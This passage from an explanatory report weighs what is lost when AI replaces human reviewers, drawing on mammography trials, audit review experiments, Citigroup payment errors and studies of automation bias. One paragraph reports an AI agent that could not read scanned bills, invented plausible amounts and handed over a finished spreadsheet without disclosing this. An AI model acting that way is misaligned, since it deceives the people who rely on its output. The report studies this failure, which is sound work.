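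The second radiologist kept reading mammograms throughout the study. When only the AI had flagged a case, the radiologists who discussed it knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the case, so the study may underestimate the AI. The study also can't show how many cancers the AI and both radiologists missed, because women had further tests only if at least one of the three had flagged them.

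The hospital has since replaced the second reader with AI in routine screening, beginning in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog, according to Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist*. In early results reported in AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the share of women flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while the share recalled fell from 2.8% to 2.5%.

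The article also reports that the hospital's detection rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women. But its own counts, 93 cancers among 16,217 women before and 154 among 26,629 after, give rates of 5.7 and 5.8. Detection probably didn't fall, but this is a before-and-after comparison and it leaves out interval cancers.

### Whether AI and radiologists miss different cancers

A German study added AI as a third reader for 15,356 women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report that cancers found rose from 105 to 115. But cases that needed a consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, about 86 more for each extra cancer found.

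The AI and the radiologists had different weaknesses. The AI found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 7 for the average radiologist. It found 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 10 for the average radiologist, though chance could explain that gap. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a lower-risk type.

Overall, though, the AI's misses don't look much more independent of a radiologist's misses than a second radiologist's do. The average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers and the AI missed 13. If all misses were independent, two radiologists would miss about 6 of the same cancers, and a radiologist and the AI about 3. The actual figures were 10 for two radiologists and an estimated 4 or 5 for a radiologist with AI, so each pairing shared roughly one and a half times as many misses as independence predicts. The pairing with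 AI did better mainly because the AI missed fewer cancers. The numbers are small and leave out any cancers that all three readers missed, so they can't rule out a real difference in independence.

### What NHS arbitrators did with the AI's recalls

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested the arbitration step. The researchers took the records of 50,000 women from two London centers and paired the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's decision or an AI's. Google made the AI and employed some of the researchers. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. Their decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

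After arbitration, one human reader plus AI caught 49.2% of cancers, and two human readers caught 48.0%. The researchers could rule out the AI pairing being more than five percentage points worse, so it met their standard for non-inferiority. Both percentages look low because they are out of all cancers found within 39 months, including those the original readers missed.

| When the cancer came to light | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
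| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the pairing with AI was almost ten percentage points ahead, because the AI flagged many cancers that people didn't find until later. Arbitration removed most of that lead. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer: 13 whose cancer the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers, and 52 whose cancer appeared at the next screening.

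Blaming the arbitrators for all 93 dismissed cancers would be unfair. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. In 36 of those 84, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who checked the mark would have found no cancer there. Arbitrators could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't analyze. And they correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it flagged a healthy woman for recall, about 25 times for every cancer they dismissed.

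Even in the version with two human readers and no AI, the arbitrators dismissed 7.4% of the cancers that the original screening had caught.

In the second NHS study, Kelly and colleagues simulated the same swap with records of 115,973 women. The number of human reads before arbitration fell by 46%, while arbitration reads rose by 60%. On their assumption that an arbitration read takes five times as long as an ordinary one, total reading time fell by 32%.

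Before arbitration, a person plus AI flagged 231 cancers that two people missed, and two people flagged 40 that a person plus AI missed. Most in both groups were higher-risk (215 and 35). The ratio favors AI even more than in Stockholm, where it was 19 to 8. But since two people did the original screening, the 231 must be mainly cancers that were found later, which Warren's arbitrators usually dismissed. Much of the gain would probably disappear in practice unless arbitrators learned when to trust the AI.

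Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI in the background on new mammograms at 12 sites. It flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human reader flagged 4% to 5%. They had set the AI's threshold using images from 2016, and the centers had since changed equipment. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rate to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. An AI that checks invoices could go wrong in the same way after a large supplier changes its billing format.

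### How second readers treat an AI's judgment

In the NHS study, the arbitrators always knew which judgment came from the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge matters. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. They saw the first reader's marks, which came from either another radiologist or an AI, and for a random half of the cases they learned which.

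The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a human or an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI, mostly because the second readers rejected more of the AI's false alarms. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

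But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. The second reader knew the marks came from an AI in seven of these cases and didn't know in six, so distrust of machines is unlikely to be the main reason. The AI's many false alarms may have made its correct marks harder to pick out.

The extra scrutiny didn't make up for those false alarms. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. Second readers were also fairly weak at finding cancers that the first reader, AI or human, had missed. They caught the cancer in only 20 of 52 such readings.

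The study was small, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. More than a third of the women had cancer, which probably made the readers more alert than in ordinary screening.

### Which of these conditions hold in an office

These trials are good evidence that a company can replace one of two reviewers with AI and still catch at least as many errors if the work resembles screening, but most office work doesn't.

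A screening reader decides only whether a woman needs more tests. A reviewer who decides whether to pay an invoice has a fairly similar task. A manager who reviews a project plan has a different kind of task because there is no fixed list of what could be wrong with the plan, so there is no obvious way to train an AI on past mistakes or set a threshold for raising an objection.

Screening programs also eventually learn whether a mammogram was read correctly, while an office often doesn't find out about its mistakes. A supplier who was paid too little will complain, but one who was paid twice may not, so if the reviewer and the AI both miss the duplicate payment, the company may never discover it.

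Arbitration is the condition a company could most easily create, but it takes staff time. At the London center that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing the second reader saved 23,019 reads and added 1,267 arbitrations. The swap therefore saves time only if settling a disagreement takes less than about 18 times as long as an ordinary read. Radiologists can settle one by looking at the images again. A company with the same ratio of saved checks to added disputes would lose time if checking an invoice took two minutes and settling a dispute with the supplier took 40.

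Without arbitration, a company has to either act on every objection or let someone ignore the AI. In Stockholm, recalling every woman flagged by either the one radiologist or the AI would have meant 4,972 recalls instead of 1,556.

Oberije and colleagues simulated using the AI as the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader, with a human second reader taking all other cases. Across 306,839 past screenings, human workload fell by 42.5%, while cancer detection barely changed (8.0 per 1,000 instead of 8.1). Staff at the AI's developer took part in the study. An office could adopt this rule without setting up a new panel, though someone would still have to settle disagreements between the two human readers.

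People who settle an AI's objections may have less reason to dismiss them in an office than in mammogram screening. Cancer is rare, so 93% of the cases that Warren's arbitrators saw involved healthy women, and the arbitrators had good reason to doubt any one flag. If 5% of a company's invoices contain an error, a larger share of the AI's objections will probably be right.

None of these trials measured any informal checks by second readers, such as noticing that an image was filed under the wrong name. The second reader's whole job is to look for cancer, so replacing that person is like replacing the reviewer in the invoice example, not the forwarding clerk.

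Kelly and colleagues found one such safeguard. Eight of the nine screening services they interviewed still used paper to move cases from one reader to the next, and staff valued the paper for checking that the correct results went out. The AI can't handle paper, so the researchers recommend making the whole process digital. They don't report how many wrong results these checks have stopped.

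## Layers of review in auditing and bank payments

The two readers of a mammogram do the same job, but offices more often arrange review by rank, with a junior doing the work and more experienced people checking it. If each rank catches errors that the others tend to miss, removing one could do more harm than one would expect from its catch rate. Accounting researchers have tested this by planting errors in audit files and asking auditors of different ranks to find them.

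### Who reads an audit file

Auditors examine a company's annual accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Junior staff do much of the detailed testing. A junior might compare a sample of recorded sales with delivery notes, then record the test, her findings and her conclusion in a working paper. A senior with a few years' experience reviews the paper, a manager reviews the file, and the partner in charge signs the opinion.

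Audits of listed companies also need an engagement quality review, which someone outside the team carries out before the firm issues its opinion. *ISQM 2*, the international standard for these reviews, asks for an evaluation of the team's significant judgments and states that the review isn't meant to establish whether the whole audit followed the rules. *AS 1220*, the American standard, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. It asks the reviewer to evaluate, among other things, how the team responded to the risk of fraud and how serious it considered the misstatements it found. The reviewer will therefore probably never see a number that a junior copied wrongly.

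The regulator's staff later studied the standard's effects. According to the PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, reviewers got involved earlier and spent more time on their reviews, but the extra time was a very small share of total audit hours. The staff found some evidence that audits had improved, though they couldn't show that the standard was the cause.

### What seeded errors reveal about each rank

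The experiments distinguish two kinds of error. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a number copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a test that doesn't fit its purpose, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. For example, a junior auditor makes a conceptual error if she looks for debts missing from a company's accounts by checking a sample of the recorded ones. Even if her arithmetic is correct, this test can't find a missing debt.

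In a 1994 experiment, Robert Ramsay found that seniors were better than managers at detecting mechanical errors, while managers were better at detecting conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down, with junior staff catching more mechanical errors than seniors and seniors catching more conceptual ones. When the researchers combined the errors caught by pairs of auditors, a junior and a senior had found more than two seniors or two juniors.

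Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that audit reviewers rarely found more than 50% of the errors planted in the files, even when the files were highly simplified. The highest rate they cite is 75%, for reviewers who specialized in the client's industry and were looking for errors common in that industry.

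That figure comes from Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*. They had seniors and managers work alone, then combined their results to simulate teams. Within their own industry, seniors again contributed mechanical catches and managers conceptual ones. Outside it, both ranks were poor at finding errors. So a firm that keeps every rank but assigns people to unfamiliar industries may lose much of the benefit of layered review.

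Owhoso and colleagues also tested real teams, which found fewer mechanical errors than the teams on paper. You would expect this if managers assume the senior has already checked the numbers. Real teams did as well as the paper ones on conceptual errors, but only within their specialty.

In *Workpaper Reviews*, Bamber and Ramsay tested 39 seniors and 35 managers to see whether reviews improve when seniors look only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones. The specialized reviews took longer and missed more errors than reviews in which everyone looked for both kinds. The difference between ranks therefore seems to come from what people know and notice, and a firm can't create it just by giving instructions.

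### Files written for their readers

A reviewer in these experiments usually reads a working paper that already includes the preparer's conclusion, so the review is a primed check, like most of the nurses' double checks in Australia. The preparer has also chosen which evidence to write down. If she overlooked a contract that contradicts her conclusion, the reviewer may see a file in which all the evidence supports it.

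*A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailor their workpapers to the preferences of whoever will review them, but that they were less aware of this tailoring when they were the reviewers. A junior auditor who knows that her manager always asks about revenue may document revenue thoroughly and take less care with inventory. According to Gold and colleagues, how well reviewers detect errors depends partly on this tailoring, whether they notice it, and how familiar they are with the preparer.

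Reviewers don't seem to know how much they miss. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that junior and senior auditors were both overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers. A firm that asks its reviewers whether a layer of review is still useful may get a confident but wrong answer.

Auditors make informal checks too. A junior may reopen a file after the review to answer a question or tidy it for storage, and notice a mistake that every reviewer missed. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at six firms in Germany what they would do if such a mistake suggested that the client's accounts were seriously wrong. They were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, and more willing in an office that treats errors as something to learn from than in one that assigns blame. Both differences appeared only for mechanical errors. In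 the more open offices, auditors were about as willing to report a colleague's error as their own.

The experiment measured what auditors thought they would do, and they may act less bravely in a real situation. But it suggests that an office can lose informal checks without losing any people. A manager who responds to layoffs by demanding that everyone get things right the first time could easily cause that loss.

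### Errors that pass every rank

Regulators inspect audits after the partner has signed, so any fault they find has passed all the firm's layers of review. The PCAOB's most serious findings are cases where the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found such a fault in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024. But inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

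These percentages show that a file can still have an important gap after several experienced people have reviewed it. They are not miss rates, because a poorly supported opinion can still be correct and nobody knows how many faults the reviewers had already fixed.

The British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reported in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements, and three needed significant ones. Faults were most common in the auditing of impairment, where auditors check whether an asset is still worth what the accounts say. Inspectors found a fault in 49% of the audits where they examined this, usually because the auditors hadn't properly questioned the company's assumptions.

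Those are conceptual errors, the kind that managers are supposed to be good at catching. Inspectors may report them partly because they choose difficult areas and care less about small arithmetic mistakes. But the FRC also lists common causes that the firms identified. Senior reviewers became involved too late to challenge the work effectively, or were too close to the detail to step back from it. Audit teams also relied too much on the previous year's approach, which can lead several people to miss the same error.

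The reviewer outside the team does not reliably solve this problem. O'Bannon (2023), in *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews*, reports that the regulator criticized 42% of the firms it inspected in 2022 over these reviews, up from 37% in 2020. These are percentages of firms, not audits, so small and large firms count equally. The failings described in the PCAOB's *Spotlight* (2023) include reviewers who lacked the necessary competence and audits that had no such review.

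### What removing one rank would cost

A made-up example shows how much the differences between ranks could matter. Suppose a file contains 50 mechanical and 50 conceptual errors. A senior catches 60% of the mechanical errors and 20% of the conceptual ones, while a manager catches 20% and 60%. Working alone, each would catch 40 of the 100 errors. Assume their misses are independent within each type of error. The last row replaces the senior with an AI that catches 95% of mechanical errors and no conceptual ones.

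| Reviewers | Mechanical errors that escape | Conceptual errors that escape | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager only | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Two managers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Senior and manager | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| AI and manager | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Removing the senior lets 28 more errors escape, compared with 20 for removing one of two managers, even though a senior and a manager have the same overall catch rate. The senior therefore stops 40% more errors from escaping than a second manager would. This gap would be smaller if the difference between the ranks were less extreme.

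Software can check copying and addition well, and replacing the senior with the AI reduces the total number of escaped errors by almost a third. But escaped conceptual errors, the kind that British inspectors most often complain about, rise from 16 to 20, and a firm that measured only its total would miss the increase. Current AI models can also question a test's design, and an AI that caught just over 20% of the conceptual errors would beat this senior on both kinds.

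The experiments give good reason to expect that ranks differ, but they don't provide reliable numbers for this table. They use planted errors, short files and auditors who know they are being studied. Most also predate modern audit software, which already prevents some of the mechanical errors that juniors and seniors used to catch.

### More AI and fewer juniors

Audit firms are changing both their tools and their staffing. The FRC says some are moving away from the traditional staffing pyramid, which has many juniors at the bottom, and using more remote teams abroad. It attributes these changes to technology, cost pressure and new professional standards, among other things. *Business Insider* reported in August 2025 that PwC planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years, partly because of AI.

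PwC and Deloitte are adopting AI agents for tasks such as analyzing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). FRC inspectors increasingly see AI that scores transactions for risk or matches them with evidence. Some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, but inspectors saw only limited use of it in the audits they examined in the past year. Their inspections therefore provide little evidence so far of how well generative AI works in audits.

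Fewer errors may enter the audit file if AI takes over part of the juniors' work. Research described in Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* found that junior team members strongly influenced the quality of the whole team's work, and that their errors rose sharply when they worked more than 55 hours a week. An AI doesn't tire during the busy season, and using it could shorten the remaining juniors' weeks.

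But juniors also learn to review by preparing work themselves. *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016) tested this with 76 accounting students who averaged about seven weeks of audit experience. Some first prepared tests of a company's investments, while others reviewed tests that someone else had prepared. All then reviewed a second file with planted errors. Those who had prepared tests found more of the mechanical errors. Students also did better when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, especially if they had prepared tests first.

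Carrasco was studying firms that send basic work to service centers, but giving that work to AI takes away the same practice. The navigation teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed caught errors partly because each person had once done the job below. For some years, an audit firm that stops hiring juniors will still have managers who once did the basic work. The loss would appear only when people who never did that work become managers, and by then the firm may have trouble tracing it to a hiring decision. One short experiment with students can't show how large that loss would be, or whether better training could prevent it.

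The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. The firms tested whether a tool worked before releasing it, but none formally monitored its effect on audit quality afterwards. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licenses. A tool can pass its test and still make audits worse, for instance if reviewers stop reading what it has approved.

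These findings are based on what the firms told the regulator in 2024, and some firms may have started measuring since. The FRC plans a further review of how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI. It also published guidance on the risks of such tools in March 2026, though ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* says the FRC was not responding to faults it had found.

The lack of measurement makes it hard to interpret the recent American results. EY's rate of serious faults fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including more use of AI, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that an improvement as large as the Big Four's would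 happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. The change could have been in the audits, the way inspectors examined them, or the regulator's attitude. In Britain, the same four firms' results were largely unchanged over the latest year, although they had less room to improve.

### Three approvals and $900 million

Banks use a simpler arrangement called two-person approval, in which one employee enters a payment and another has to approve it before the money moves. This makes theft harder, because a thief needs an accomplice, and it gives the second employee a chance to notice a typing error. For large or unusual payments, a bank may also require a third person's approval.

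Three people handled a Citigroup payment in August 2020 and all made the same mistake, according to a 2021 decision by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuit. The bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software could make this payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirected the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required settings in three fields, but all three people believed one field was enough. The contractor who entered the payment filled in only that one, and a second contractor and a Citi manager approved it. Citigroup sent out about $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money.

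The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning looked normal. Staff discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citi fought them in court until it won on appeal in 2022.

All three people shared a false belief about the screen, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

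In April 2024 Citi made a much larger mistake, which the *Financial Times* reported the following February. An employee meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited $81 trillion. The employee had used a rarely needed backup screen, where the amount field already contained a row of zeros. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error. About 90 minutes after the credit was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank.

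The third person helped in 2024 because he or she saw the entry's effect on the balances, while the first two had looked at the entry itself. In the balances, $81 trillion stood out because it was more than 30 times the bank's total assets. The same difference in perspective helped the ships' plotters. But if the employee had credited $28,000 instead of $280, the balances might have looked ordinary.

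Timing also mattered. The 2024 entry was still inside the bank when somebody caught it, but nobody caught the Revlon error until a day later, after the money had reached the lenders' accounts. A check on balances can therefore replace an approval only for transactions that the bank can reverse, and an AI agent that sends money out in seconds would leave fewer of them.

A useful third check on the Revlon payment would have compared the total about to leave the bank with the interest due that day. This comparison would not have required any understanding of the three fields, so a person or a few lines of software could have made it.

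## Whether the people who remain can catch AI errors

Companies that cut layers because of AI often keep someone to approve what the AI produces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Companies hope that one reviewer who looks for errors can make up for losing several people who only noticed them occasionally.

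The reviewer in the invoice example might not have to be very good at catching AI errors. Even without the clerk, she matched the original chain by catching 30% of the AI's 20 errors. If the AI made 40 errors, she would have to catch 65% to do the same.

### How many of an AI's mistakes reviewers catch

The best-known worry is automation bias, or trusting a machine's answer too readily. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each answered 16 questions alone, then could revise those answers after seeing an AI's answers and cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

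The physicians did much less well on the questions that the AI got wrong. The published counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, which ended as follows:

| What the physician did when the AI was wrong | Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Had the right answer and kept it | 31 |
| Had the right answer and gave it up | 17 |
| Had a wrong answer and stayed wrong | 44 |

The physicians caught 34% of the AI's mistakes. Automation bias explains at most 17 of the 61 they missed, because in the other 44 cases they hadn't initially known the answer. Their initial answers were wrong on 48% of the questions the AI got wrong, but on only 27% of those it got right, so the physicians and the AI tended to get the same questions wrong. The AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it.

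The AI in this study ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026. The physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Most office reviewers don't have to, so automation bias may be worse in offices.

Automation bias was less common in two studies of pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led specialists to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which this happened in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 10% of the 120 times the AI was wrong. The comparable figure for Chanda's physicians is 17 in 92, or 18%.

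### Mistakes that look like careful work

People who write in a hurry often leave signs of it, such as a half-finished sentence or a missing date, and reviewers learn to check more carefully when they see them. But an AI's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones.

In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked 20 primary care physicians to review the drafts. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 did not adequately address the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* puts the average miss rate at two-thirds, close to the rate for Chanda's physicians. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

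AI agents can also hide a failure behind a plausible result. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with human professionals on the same 16 tasks. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A reviewer who looked only at the spreadsheet would probably have approved it, but opening a single bill would have shown that the numbers were made up. Newer agents read scanned documents much better than these 2025 agents did, so such failures are rarer now, but they are no easier to notice when they happen.

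Reviewers don't always choose checks that could expose the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They missed defects that produced no error message, yet felt confident, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of that kind of fault. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms that every invoice has a supplier, an amount and an order number is running a generic check.

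### Mistakes that become rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common.

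Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly increased the misses, because the typical student missed more than half the cancerous cells and the majority outvoted those who saw them. A company can avoid this by letting any one reviewer stop a payment. But its reviewers would still share the tendency to say everything is fine, and errors in its invoices may be much rarer than one in ten.

A better AI can therefore lower the share of errors the reviewer catches, and it may also reduce her effort. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who had 181 recruiters evaluate 44 job applications each. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality AI or none.

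In the invoice example, though, a better AI would rarely increase the number of errors that escape. Suppose the reviewer catches a third of the AI's 20 errors, so about 13 escape. If a better AI makes only 10 errors, at most 10 can escape, even if she stops looking. More errors can escape than before only if she was catching more than half of the original 20. For example, if she caught 80% of the 20, 4 escaped, and if she then catches only half of the 10, 5 escape.

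Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying a self-interested reviewer for accuracy becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes effort she values at $1 and always finds any error, and the company pays her for each invoice that turns out right. If the AI errs once in 10 invoices, checking raises her chance of being paid by 10 percentage points, so the reward has to be at least $10 per invoice. If it errs once in 1,000, the reward has to be at least $1,000. Random spot checks don't help, because almost every invoice the company samples will be correct whether or not she looked. Real reviewers also have professional pride, which the proof leaves out.

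### More output for each reviewer

AI can produce work much faster than people can read it. A reviewer who has to check 240 invoices in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If AI raises the number to 2,400, she has 12 seconds.

Time pressure didn't make the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure. Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Some described approving commands without examining them.

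Checking AI's work properly can use up the time it saves. Wang and colleagues recorded 48 professionals at work and let them use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those without AI. Those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because of the time they spent checking and debugging the result. But only about a quarter of the 48 used AI at all, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps. The slowdown figure therefore comes from about three people, who may also have been less expert. AI agents working alone took about 88% less time than people, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower.

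Results for patient messages also differ. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations, that physicians may take longer to edit AI drafts than to write their own replies. At New York University, AI drafts cut response times by 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but this could be because the drafts were good or because clinicians checked them too little.

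People can approve software's decisions with very little checking. ProPublica found that physicians at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests Cigna would pay for and picked out the mismatches. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would never have come back to the physicians who signed them. The company replied that the process covered common, inexpensive services and took place after treatment.

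Cigna's software followed fixed rules, but the same thing could happen with a modern AI. The number of physicians who signed is almost useless for estimating the catch rate. A company can easily measure the time they spent on each claim, which is a much better guide.

### When human review lowers accuracy

A reviewer can also overrule an AI that was right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid about 3,500 members of the US public to judge whether factual statements were true. The participants could search the web, and most also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. They later estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access.

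| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Estimate with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People, who see the AI's view of every statement | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI when it is confident, people for the rest | 74.9% | 86.7% |

People working without AI were right 68.9% of the time. With GPT-4o, having people review every statement made little difference overall (in an earlier round it scored 73.5%, marginally above the AI alone). The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. With the newer model, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements under that arrangement but would barely improve accuracy, and having them review every statement would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

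Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but this reduced effort did little harm. The main problem was that participants trusted their own judgment too much and overruled good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The estimates for the newer model assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Both models probably did better than the table shows, since 12 of 20 apparent mistakes by the newer one came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Trained reviewers with access to internal records might add more than members of the public. Wrongly overruling the AI also has different consequences in an office. In fact-checking it produces an error, but a reviewer who wrongly stops a payment usually causes only a delay.

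### What the law asks of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring, and granting or reclaiming public benefits, but not those for paying suppliers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override the output and stop the system. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to verify each match separately.

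These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate for the overseer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount, and that if they delegate the checking to another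 AI, a person still has to verify the result.

Since January 2025, a narrower rule in California has required a licensed health professional, not an AI alone, to make any decision to deny care on medical grounds. The rule can stop an insurer from removing the physician, but it may not ensure that errors are caught, since Cigna had licensed physicians too.

### Skills that fade or never form

Even a good reviewer may get worse after years of working with AI. The most direct evidence comes from four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one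 such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

The review points out that nobody assigned patients at random, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. Critics also suspected fatigue, because the doctors did about 1,380 procedures in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could lose the habit of searching carefully more quickly. The review found no other study that tested the effect directly.

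The problem is bigger for the workers who will review AI in ten years, because many of them are supposed to be learning the job now. A programmer interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The ships' navigators and the accounting students learned to catch errors partly by doing the work themselves, but someone who starts out with AI may never learn to.

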